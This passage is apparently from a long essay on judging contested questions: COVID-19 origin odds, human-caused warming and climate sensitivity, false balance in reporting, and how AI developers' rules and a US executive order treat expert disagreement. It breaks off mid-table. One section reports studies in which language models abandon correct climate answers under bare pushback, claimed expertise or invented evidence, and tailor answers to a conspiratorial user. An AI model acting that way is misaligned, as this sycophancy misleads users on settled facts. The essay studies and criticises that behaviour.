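They hardly disagree about the insertion. Miller's ratio favours a leak even more than Wilf's does. But their ratios for the market differ so much that Wilf ends up at 95% for a leak and Stansifer at 99% against. If Wilf had accepted van Treuren's ratio for the market and kept his own for the insertion, he would have ended up at 33 to 1 for a natural origin. He has since said that a leak is clearly more likely if the market evidence is weak, and that the dispute is about whether it is weak.

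Their full analyses included starting odds and many other items. The judges ended with odds of roughly 280 to 1 and 1,300 to 1 in favor of a natural origin, though neither relied on the calculation. Stansifer doubted that the method was appropriate, and van Treuren thought it made reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective.

### Why the totals were too extreme

In one slide, Miller multiplied about twenty factors and put the chance of a leak at around 1 in 50 trillion trillion. He wasn't serious, as Alexander later acknowledged in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, but the slide illustrates a common mistake. If each of twenty ratios is too high by a factor of two, their product is too high by a factor of about a million. If the errors are in random directions, they partly cancel, but the product is still typically wrong by a factor of about 20.

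Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the items are independent under each hypothesis. Miller gave a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose one odd feature of the furin site and a 1 in 20 chance that they would choose another, which multiply to 1 in 200. But scientists who wanted to test unusual sites might well have chosen both. If half of those who chose the first would also choose the second, the combined chance is 1 in 20, and this evidence against a leak is ten times weaker.

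Each ratio also depends on an argument that might be wrong. Suppose you are 95% sure of Miller's reasoning about the market, but think there is a 5% chance that Wilf is right and that a leak had a 10% chance of surfacing there. The overall probability of a leak surfacing at the market is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%. That is fifty times Miller's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he is wrong. The same applies to the virologist Michael Worobey's estimate, given to NPR, that the odds of such a coincidence were 1 in 10,000. Even if that number is right, it isn't the probability of a leak, just as 0.007% wasn't the probability that Planet Nine doesn't exist.

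Wilf reduced his own ratios to allow for mistakes of this kind. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complains that this lost him the debate, because the judges averaged his cautious numbers with Miller's extreme ones. He is right that nobody can fairly compare the totals if only one side discounts its evidence, but both judges said they hadn't decided by the totals. Discounting can also go too far. Alexander notes that someone who lists a hundred things that could stop the sun from rising, and gives each a 1% chance out of modesty, will conclude that it probably won't rise tomorrow.

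Wilf also pointed out that if the market cases were a 1 in 10,000 coincidence on one hypothesis and the insertion a 1 in 10,000 coincidence on the other, something very improbable happened whichever is true. It is more likely that someone has miscalculated. Alexander compared six people's analyses of the debate, including his own, and found that their totals spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Without Miller's, they spanned about seven, and the totals of the four people who weren't debaters still differed by a factor of 50.

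### Which differences are reasonable

Some of the disagreement comes from priors that no records can settle. Frederic Bushman, a microbiologist, says in the University of Pennsylvania's *Inside the Debate Over the Origins of COVID-19* that natural spillover is the default because it has happened repeatedly. Someone else might start from how often laboratories have accidents. In the Rootclaim debate, Wilf estimated a 15% yearly risk of an accident at the Wuhan institute, van Treuren 5% and Miller 2%. Wilf and Miller expected a serious natural coronavirus pandemic every 20 years, and Stansifer every 160. Like Paul's view of debt as a motive for theft, these are guesses with some support, and it would be hard to call any of them irrational.

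Missing data leaves even more room for disagreement. An engineered virus needs a close relative to build on, so it matters whether the institute had an unpublished one. Wilf put the probability at 50%, van Treuren at 1% and Miller at 0.1%. Deigin argued that laboratories always have a backlog of unpublished samples. Miller replied that the institute had published lists of its viruses as recently as mid-2019 and had no reason to hide a new one. The institute's records might settle this, but WHO's advisers asked China for information about its coronavirus work and didn't get enough to judge.

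Chinese authorities had reasons to hide an illegal wildlife trade as well as a laboratory accident. They also held back evidence about the market, including genetic data from the swabs, which they didn't release until 2023. If they would probably have been secretive in either case, the likelihood ratio of their secrecy is close to 1, which makes it weak evidence of a laboratory accident.

An answer about the origin of COVID-19 is not reasonable if it depends on leaving out known evidence. Supporters of the lab-leak theory sometimes cite 92 possible cases from before the market outbreak, but according to Miller, later tests found that none of those patients had had COVID-19. It would also be wrong to say that investigators have cleared the Wuhan institute, because WHO's advisers wrote that they could neither rule out an accident nor prove one.

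Political motives have distorted the argument too. When Gabbard released her documents in June 2026, she said that Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, had funded the research that "sparked COVID". DiResta (2026) checked the documents for *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* and found nothing that connects US-funded work to the virus. They even show that intelligence officials decided against using Fauci as an outside reviewer because he would seem to have a conflict of interest. DiResta still calls a leak plausible.

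The same release contained a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, the assessment concluded that every condition for an accidental release of a modified virus was present at the institute. Whatever Gabbard's motives were, that is a reason to raise the prior probability of an accident, but it isn't evidence that one happened.

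Scientists can have motives as well. Alexander, who favours a natural origin, accuses some Western virologists of trying to convince the public early on that a leak wasn't worth considering. A suspicious date can also mislead. The CIA's new director released the agency's assessment two days after he took office, but the previous administration had asked for it. A motive is a good reason to check someone's evidence more carefully, but it can't show where the virus came from.

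### What an outsider can conclude

Most people can't evaluate furin cleavage sites, so they have to decide whom to trust and on what. Virologists are better at judging whether a genome looks natural. Their expertise helps less in determining whether a laboratory concealed an accident, and intelligence agencies may have reports on that question that nobody else has seen. Since the two groups have partly different evidence, their disagreement doesn't show that either has reasoned badly.

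Counting the agencies on each side is a poor way to settle the question. They see much of the same reporting, so their conclusions aren't independent, and low-confidence judgments are easily reversed. "Experts are split" is accurate but wrongly suggests even odds, when the scientists and forecasters lean clearly towards an animal origin. Saying flatly that the virus came from the market would leave out the withheld records and the agencies that disagree.

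An outsider does best to lean towards a natural origin and give a range. The forecasters' 75% is a sensible starting point because they studied the question in depth, drew on the Rootclaim debate, and had no stake in the answer. Credences from about 50% to 90% seem reasonable on the public evidence. Someone well outside that range should be able to say what they know about the market or the Wuhan institute that others have missed.

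By the standard of the jurors who needed 90% to convict, a 75% probability is enough to think it more likely than not that the virus came from an animal, but not enough to believe it. New evidence could also change that probability quickly. Finding a direct ancestor of SARS-CoV-2 in a stored sample from a wildlife farm would raise it close to 100%, and finding the same virus in the Wuhan institute's pre-pandemic records would lower it most of the way to zero.

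## Human-caused warming, where only one answer is reasonable

The only reasonable answer to "Are humans warming the climate?" is yes. Climate scientists have long public records of the air, the oceans and the Sun that settle this question, while people who study the origin of COVID-19 lack records that might settle theirs. The climate records still leave a range of reasonable answers about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause.

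### Ruling out the alternatives

Physicists have known since about 1860 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. Its concentration in the air has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420. Plants take up slightly less of the heavier form of carbon, carbon-13, so coal and oil contain less of it too. The share of carbon-13 in the air has fallen as carbon dioxide has risen. We would expect this if the extra carbon came from burning fuel, but not if it came from volcanoes.

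That shows where the gas came from, not that it caused the warming. Measurements also count against two other explanations, a brighter Sun and the release of heat stored in the oceans. A brighter Sun would warm the whole atmosphere, while extra carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. Balloons and satellites have recorded the second pattern. Ozone loss explains some of the stratospheric cooling, but a brighter Sun would not cause any, and satellites have found no upward trend in sunlight since 1978. If the oceans had been heating the air, they would have lost heat, but they have gained it.

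Multiplying likelihood ratios was risky in the Rootclaim debate because a single mistaken argument could dominate the result. It is less risky here because the evidence comes from separate instruments. A fault in the satellites that measure sunlight wouldn't affect ocean thermometers or the carbon in air samples.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human-caused warming since the late nineteenth century reached 1.37°C in 2025. Averaged over the decade to 2025, observed warming was 1.26°C and human-caused warming was 1.24°C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. The top of the range exceeds the observed warming because natural factors may have cooled the planet slightly. Even the bottom of the range is about four-fifths of the observed warming. People can reasonably put the human contribution at 1.1°C or 1.4°C, but not at zero.

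### The consensus in the literature

A scientific consensus is broad agreement among a field's specialists that the evidence has established a claim. John Cook and colleagues measured the consensus on human-caused warming in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). They rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011. About 33% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66% took no position. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97% endorsed that view.

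The 97% leaves out the two-thirds of papers whose abstracts took no position on the cause of warming, and critics object to this. But a paper on coral or crop yields has little reason to restate that cause in its abstract, much as a paper on vaccines doesn't restate that germs cause disease. Cook and colleagues also asked the papers' authors to rate them in full. Only about 36% of the papers rated this way took no position, and 97% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues examined a random sample of 3,000 more recent climate papers and found four sceptical of human-caused warming.

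Counting papers adds no new measurement of the climate, and because researchers read each other's work and use the same temperature records, 3,000 papers are far from 3,000 independent findings. The count is most useful to people who can't judge the evidence themselves. They can learn from it that specialists who could make their names by overturning the accepted view have looked for ways to do so and have very rarely published one.

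### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, describes uncertainty on two scales. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees. Its likelihood scale gives probabilities. The IPCC has moved up that scale on whether humans caused most of the recent warming:

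| Year of report | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Likely | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Very likely | 90–100% |
| 2013 | Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| 2021 | None: human influence on warming stated as "unequivocal" | |

In 2001, the IPCC's wording allowed up to a one-in-three chance that something other than human activity was the main cause of warming. A careful person could have suspended judgment then, but by 2021 that was no longer reasonable.

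Like the IPCC, the CIA stated both a likelihood and a level of confidence when it judged a laboratory origin more likely "with low confidence". Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's likelihood terms. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people who read the IPCC's sentences took "very likely" to mean well below 90%. Printing the number beside the word reduces this misunderstanding.

### How much warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide?

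Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the average surface temperature if carbon dioxide doubles and the climate then settles. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting sea ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight. These are feedbacks. If each degree of warming causes feedbacks that add a fraction f of a degree, and that addition causes further feedbacks, the total is:

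climate sensitivity = 1.2°C × (1 + f + f² + …) = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

Water vapour and sea ice make f about 0.5, which doubles the warming to 2.4°C. Clouds are harder to estimate. If they add 0.1 to f, the sensitivity is 3°C. If they add 0.2, it is 4°C, and if they add 0.25, it is 4.8°C. Modest differences in the cloud estimate therefore change the sensitivity a lot, especially at the high end.

The main estimates are:

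| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5 to 4 (likely), 2 to 5 (very likely) |
| James Hansen and colleagues, 2023 | 4.8°C | 3.6 to 6.0 |
| James Hansen and colleagues, 2026 | 4 to 5°C | "Greater than 99%" sure it is well above 3 |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.4 to 3.4 (66%), 2.1 to 4.0 (90%) |

The IPCC had high confidence in the lower limit of 2°C but only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C. *Climate Sensitivity*, a commentator's blog post, describes the figure as the one uncertain number in an otherwise firm set, and says this attracts people who have already decided that the mainstream estimate is too high or too low.

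The best-known case for a higher number comes from James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist. His 2023 estimate relied largely on the ancient climate because, according to Scientific American's *Earth Reacts to Greenhouse Gases More Strongly Than We Thought*, he and his co-authors doubted that climate models capture all the feedbacks. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, give four arguments:

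- New studies put the last ice age about 6 or 7°C colder than the present climate, not 4°C as scientists long assumed. The same changes in greenhouse gases and ice therefore had a larger effect.
- Satellites show that the Earth has reflected less sunlight since 2000. Hansen and colleagues attribute most of this to changes in clouds, which would imply a strong cloud feedback.
- The Sun was about 6% dimmer when ice last reached the equator, some 600 million years ago. They argue that only a sensitive climate could freeze over with so small a change.
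- The warming since 1970 may understate the effect of carbon dioxide, because pollution was hiding some of it.

The last argument depends on aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Nobody measured their total cooling effect between 1970 and 2005, so scientists have to model it. The same observed warming fits a sensitivity of about 3°C if the cooling effect stayed constant, 4.5°C if it grew by 0.5 watts per square metre, and 6°C if it grew by 1 watt per square metre. Hansen and colleagues call this the least reliable of their four arguments.

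Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity*, challenge the use of the ice age to estimate climate sensitivity. A huge ice sheet covered much of North America and changed where the oceans cooled and how clouds responded. In their simulations, this amplified the cooling, so the same feedbacks would be weaker in a world warmed by carbon dioxide alone. They found a similar effect in the Pliocene, a warm period about 3 million years ago that they describe as the closest past parallel to near-term warming. After correcting for both effects, they estimated a sensitivity of 2.8°C.

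The two groups disagree less about how cold the ice age was than about what it implies for a planet without those ice sheets. As with the football analysts' clubs, a comparison is informative only if it allows for the right differences. Hansen's central estimate is within the IPCC's very likely range, so it is not unreasonable. His 99% certainty is harder to defend, because it leaves almost no room for error in his interpretation of the ice age, which Cooper and colleagues dispute. The 2.8°C estimate is also a single group's result and depends on its simulations of ancient clouds.

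Hansen and colleagues also offered a test, predicting in June 2026 that 2026 would be the hottest year on record. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather gave this a probability of 26.6%. A record year would favour Hansen's forecast but would be weak evidence about climate sensitivity, because a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, could also produce one. More years of satellite cloud data should be more informative. The IPCC's next assessment cycle doesn't end until 2029 or 2030, according to Geden (2025), so its official range may lag behind the research until then.

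### False balance

False balance means presenting two answers as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. An article does this if it gives equal space to someone who denies that humans are warming the climate, but not if it sets Hansen against Cooper on climate sensitivity, since their disagreement is real.

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a sample of 636 articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it. Another 35% covered both views but emphasised the human contribution. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and another 6% presented only doubts about it.

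Not every balanced article in the sample was a mistake. Equal space was more defensible in the early years, because the evidence was much weaker in 1988 than in 2002. Coverage has since changed. In 2021, Lucy McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and colleagues reported that about 90% of a sample of newspaper articles published in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019 represented the science accurately.

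Quoting one expert on each side misleads readers about how much experts agree. If 97% of experts agree and a reporter picks two at random, the two will disagree about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). If experts are evenly split, the two will disagree half the time. A reader who assumes the reporter picked at random will therefore treat the disagreement as evidence for an even split over a 97% consensus, with a likelihood ratio of almost 9. But a reporter who always looks for one expert on each side will find them in either case, so the true ratio is close to 1.

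False balance can distort readers' judgment even when they know the real numbers. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims about economic policy. Some people also read a comment from an economist on each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less sharply between claims on which economists nearly all agreed and claims on which they were divided. Both groups saw the same counts, so the distortion can't be due to ignorance of the numbers. It may arise because readers remember a vivid argument more easily than a count.

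False balance matters to anyone who answers factual questions, including the AI companies whose rules warn their models against it. If an answer gives each side a paragraph of equal length, adding "but 97% of scientists agree" may not undo the impression that the two sides are equally well supported. It is safer to describe the minority's argument briefly and explain why most experts reject it.

### Pressing models to abandon correct answers

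Language models can also create false balance by giving different answers to users with different opinions. UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London examined this in *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, released at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026), the report covers up to 33 models, nine sets of climate and environmental questions, 13 languages and 656 questions about climate policy.

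The best models answered 88 to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but even the strongest scored only 71 to 77% when judging whether evidence supported or contradicted a claim. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) adds that models averaged 33.8%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing, on whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. Average accuracy also varied by language, from 88.6% in English to 78.3% in Swahili.

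In the test of 15 models, the researchers began with climate answers that the models had got right. They then objected by simply disagreeing, claiming expertise or presenting invented evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, calls this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

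About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. If about a third of the correct answers changed in total, the first objection reversed roughly a quarter of all the correct answers, which is a lot for an objection that contains no argument.

A user's disagreement is some evidence, but on a settled question it should have very little effect. Suppose a model's odds that carbon dioxide is the main driver of warming are 10,000 to 1, and that the user's objection is ten times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. The objection lowers the odds to 1,000 to 1. If the user claims to be a climate scientist, and that makes the objection 100 times as probable instead of ten, the odds fall to 100 to 1, or about 99%. A study the model doesn't recognize might deserve more weight, but the model should first consider whether the study exists and, if it can search,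 look for it.

Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report can't be used to compare products, because it names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them. He also ran a small test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false climate claims and the same three kinds of pressure, for 27 conversations in total. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept stating that the claims were false, but the free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations. In four of those five, Illingworth had told it that he was a climate scientist. With so few conversations, the test mainly shows that results can vary a great deal between products.

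Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) warns that the many news stories about the report all describe one research project and are not replications. Challenging only correct answers is also a problem, because a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. A fuller test would also correct the model's mistakes, to see whether it responds to good objections more than to bad ones.

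A chatbot can change its answers based on a user's apparent views, even if the user doesn't argue with it. The campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots with two personas, one with conventional views and one with conspiratorial views. According to the AI Incident Database, a chatbot told the conspiratorial persona that one of the questions behind the UN climate conference was "is the sky getting warmer", as if that were still unsettled. Meta's chatbot gave both personas much the same information. Radio Free's *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies denial and disinformation* (2025) reports the campaigners' view that chatbots can adapt an answer to a user without endorsing misleading claims.

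### A disagreement that ended in October 2026

The question of what causes global warming was settled over decades, much more gradually than the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

Suppose the variables in a long list of equations, such as x − y = 3 and y − z = 5, are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and counting starts again at 0 after 99. If a solution satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because choosing a value for x fixes every variable connected to it, and there are only 100 values to try. If the best solution satisfies only 99% of the equations, this method can fail, because one bad equation passes its error on to the rest. Roughly, the conjecture is that, when variables can take enough values, finding a solution that satisfies even 1% of the equations is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which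 nobody knows a fast method.

Experts had reasons to doubt the Unique Games Conjecture. In *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research*, Aaronson explained that a fast algorithm might exist, or that the problem might be hard without being NP-hard. Researchers had already found a faster algorithm than they would expect for a typical NP-hard problem. But *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes a proof by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra of a weaker version, in which the best solution satisfies only about half of the equations. This made the conjecture more plausible but left it open. Specialists who had read the same papers could still reasonably disagree about whether the conjecture was true.

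On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of a conjecture, found by its AI, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean had verified step by step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had never doubted the conjecture, "even while many of her colleagues did". Their doubt may have been reasonable at the time, but it is unreasonable for anyone who knows about the proof to doubt the conjecture now.

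An expert majority isn't always a scientific consensus. The same release also settled a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. They had made an informed guess about an unsolved problem, whereas the agreement about warming rests on measurements that have already ruled out the main alternatives.

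A model that finished training before October 2026 has no information about the proof unless it searches for it, just as the astronomer who stopped reading in 2021 knew only 11 of the 25 orbits. A model trained later may still get the answer wrong, because the conjecture was open for 24 years and most writing about it dates from then. Bhangale and Khot (2019) call it "a central open problem in computer science", which was accurate at the time but will remain in training data now that the conjecture has been proved.

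Counting documents is the wrong way to resolve the conflict. A paper from 2019 would call the conjecture open whether or not somebody was going to prove it in 2026, so it is no evidence about whether a proof exists now. Even a thousand such papers can't outweigh one verified proof. A model therefore needs to track when its sources were written. If it can search, it should check whether an old dispute is still going on before describing the two sides. If it can't, it should say when its information ends.

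## What OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government ask of models

How a model treats a split among experts depends partly on the instructions its developer trains it to follow, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish theirs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains principles and sample replies labelled as compliant or as violations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) puts more weight on character and judgment. The US government also sets conditions for any language model its agencies buy.

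### OpenAI's rules on facts and opinions

The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 separates factual questions from moral ones. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. Slavery and genocide are exceptions, and the model should plainly call them wrong.

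When there are several perspectives on a topic, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". If there is no valid opposing view, OpenAI wants a direct answer without "false neutrality". The model may explain that no evidence supports a theory, but it shouldn't try to talk the user out of believing it.

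Many questions are partly factual and partly moral, and OpenAI's example handles one of them badly. Its approved reply on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy mentions more money for public services as a reason for and less investment as a reason against. How much investment would fall is a factual question that economists study, but the reply omits their findings. A reader could easily conclude that the size of the effect is a matter of political opinion.

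Users and developers can override the rule about objectivity. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so for a user who may not know about the instruction. OpenAI generally allows this, but it doesn't want outside developers' settings to bias answers where people expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT.

### When to express uncertainty

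As a rule of thumb, OpenAI asks the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. A confident answer earns 4p points on average, a hedged one earns 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and no answer earns 2. Answering confidently scores highest when p is above 50%, and not answering scores highest when p is below 50%, so hedging is never the single best choice.

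Now suppose a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of earning 0. A confident answer then earns an average of 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4, which beats hedging only if p is above 5/6, about 83%. Hedging is now best between 50% and 83%, a range that includes the forecasters' 75% for a natural origin of COVID-19. OpenAI assigns no points, but it asks for more explicit uncertainty when mistakes would have serious consequences, which has much the same effect.

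By default, the model should use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. These phrases sound natural in conversation, but "I think" could mean 55% or 90%. Readers in Budescu's research misjudged even the IPCC's carefully defined terms until they saw the numbers. A user who asks a question like where COVID-19 came from, and doesn't think to ask for a number, misses the most useful part of the answer.

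### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values because they will meet situations their instructions don't cover. The new version reorganises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

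Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the Model Spec includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, among the new principles. It also notes that OpenAI has removed most of its detailed rules about style.

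Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should still approach questions objectively by default, and shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The rulebook's 2025 version already let a model choose a side under pressure if it reminded the user that its answer might not reflect its developer's view. But the approved reply to a user who demanded a choice was to flip an imaginary coin. The user learns nothing from a coin flip, so permission to take a side is an improvement if the model also gives its reasons.

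In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions passage by passage. He finds them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users. He regrets the loss of sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't regard as matters of style.

His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 examples have the same weakness on factual questions. Being told that the Earth isn't flat, or that tall people should be allowed to play sports, teaches a model little about how to answer questions about Planet Nine. An example in which the evidence favoured one answer by three to one would be more useful.

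Neither version reliably describes what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and its tests of models released before the revision found compliance rates from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". It also wants Claude to be willing to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked and, like most professionals who deal with the public, to generally not volunteer its political opinions.

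The constitution also asks for calibrated uncertainty, meaning Claude's confidence in a claim should match the evidence, even when this contradicts official scientific or government bodies. Giving a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy counts as a failure of honesty.

OpenAI's rule bases the attention each view gets on its acceptance and evidence. Under Anthropic's, Claude needs to present several views only where there is no consensus. There is a consensus that humans are causing warming, so one answer is enough, but there is none on climate sensitivity, so Claude should describe both Hansen's estimate and the lower ones.

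Consensus is an imperfect test of which answers are reasonable. People may disagree because some have political motives, as in parts of the argument about COVID-19. Specialists can also agree about something nobody has established, as most did about Aaronson and Kuperberg's question before the answer turned out to be the opposite of what they expected. The demand for calibration helps because it requires Claude to consider the evidence as well as the number of people on each side.

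Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate situations. They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can change how it behaves elsewhere. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when it wouldn't benefit the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping people. A rule to present two sides of every question could plausibly have a similar effect, teaching a model that avoiding complaints matters more than getting the answer right.

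Anthropic accepts that judgment is less predictable than rules and harder for outsiders to evaluate. If Claude gives a minority view two sentences in one conversation and two paragraphs in another, a critic can't point to a rule that it broke. OpenAI's approach makes some violations easier to identify, although the phrase "level of acceptance and evidential support" also leaves plenty to judgment. Mowshowitz thinks the 2026 revision has, if anything, widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on virtue.

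### The federal rules

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

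In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write both principles into their contracts and obtain basic documents from the seller, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. The office did not set a minimum score for truthfulness, so much depends on how each agency interprets the documents and complaints.

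The US government's neutrality condition is stricter than OpenAI's rules about developers. A contractor who secretly told an agency's chatbot to argue against affirmative action would violate this condition, but OpenAI's 2025 example allows the same hidden instruction.

The rule on uncertainty is good, and it applies to the government's own claims too. The White House presents a laboratory origin of COVID-19 as the truth. The records that might settle the matter are missing and the intelligence agencies disagree, so a model that followed the order would have to contradict the White House by calling the question open. A company that wants to keep its contract might hesitate to sell such a model. Senator Ed Markey warned in 2025 that the order would give companies a financial reason to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration.

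The order also treats some factual questions as ideology. Its examples of ideological content include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. People use these terms to make political arguments, but whether referees give dark-skinned players more red cards for the same fouls is a factual question, and 29 research teams tried to answer a version of it with data. A model that avoided the subject to seem neutral would violate the order's demand for scientific inquiry.

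### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a different standard for controversial questions, which he calls maximum equal approval. People on each side of a controversy should be equally likely to consider the answer fair, and as many people as possible should consider it fair. By this standard, an answer that 60% of each side considers fair is better than one that 80% of one side and 40% of the other consider fair, and an answer that 75% of each side considers fair is better still.

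This standard is attractive mainly because anyone can test it. A company can show the same answer to people on both sides and count how many call it fair, without first deciding who is right. A model also does better by this standard if it describes each side's reasons in terms that side's supporters would recognise. People who try to write a balanced answer often think they have done this when they haven't. And people can call an answer fair without agreeing with it.

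This may be as close to neutral as a model can get on a moral question, but it has a weakness on factual questions, where people may call an answer unfair simply because it says they are wrong.

### A popular belief with weak support

*The Effect of Sugar on Behavior or Cognition in Children* (Mark Wolraich and colleagues, 1995) found no effect on behaviour, though many parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive. The paper combined 23 controlled trials in which neither the children nor the people observing them knew who had eaten sugar. It couldn't exclude a small effect or an effect on some children.

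A year earlier, Daniel Hoover and Richard Milich had found a likely reason for the belief. They gave a sugar-free drink to boys whose mothers considered them sensitive to sugar, and told half the mothers that it contained a large dose of sugar. Those mothers rated their sons as more hyperactive than the other mothers did.

Under the federal order, a parent who asks about this would get the simplest answer. The order doesn't mention how many people believe a claim, so the model should report what the trials found and the small uncertainty that remains.

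Claude's answer depends on whose consensus counts. If parents are included, there is no consensus, and Claude should present both views. But a lack of "empirical" consensus most naturally means disagreement among people who have studied the evidence, and the need for calibration also supports that reading. Claude should therefore say that sugar probably has no such effect, and could explain why so many parents think they have seen one.

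OpenAI's 2025 wording is harder to apply because it combines how widely a view is accepted with how strong the evidence is, and doesn't specify how to weigh them. Suppose 80% of parents hold the belief, but the evidence gives it a 5% chance of being true. If the model averaged the two, it would devote more than 40% of its answer to defending the belief. If it used only the evidence, the share would be 5%. The separate rule for factual questions favours the evidence, so the most sensible reading is that popularity is a reason to mention and explain a belief, but not to defend it.

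The question may also take the belief for granted. If a parent asks how long a child's sugar high will last, a model that answers "about an hour" endorses the belief without stating it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August 2026 update to the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Under the 2025 rule against sycophancy, models should already give a parent who is certain about sugar the same facts as one who is curious.

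Maximum equal approval could give the opposite result. Here are three possible answers, with invented approval rates:

| Answer | Believers who call it fair | Doubters who call it fair |
|---|---|---|
| "No, that's a myth." | 30% | 95% |
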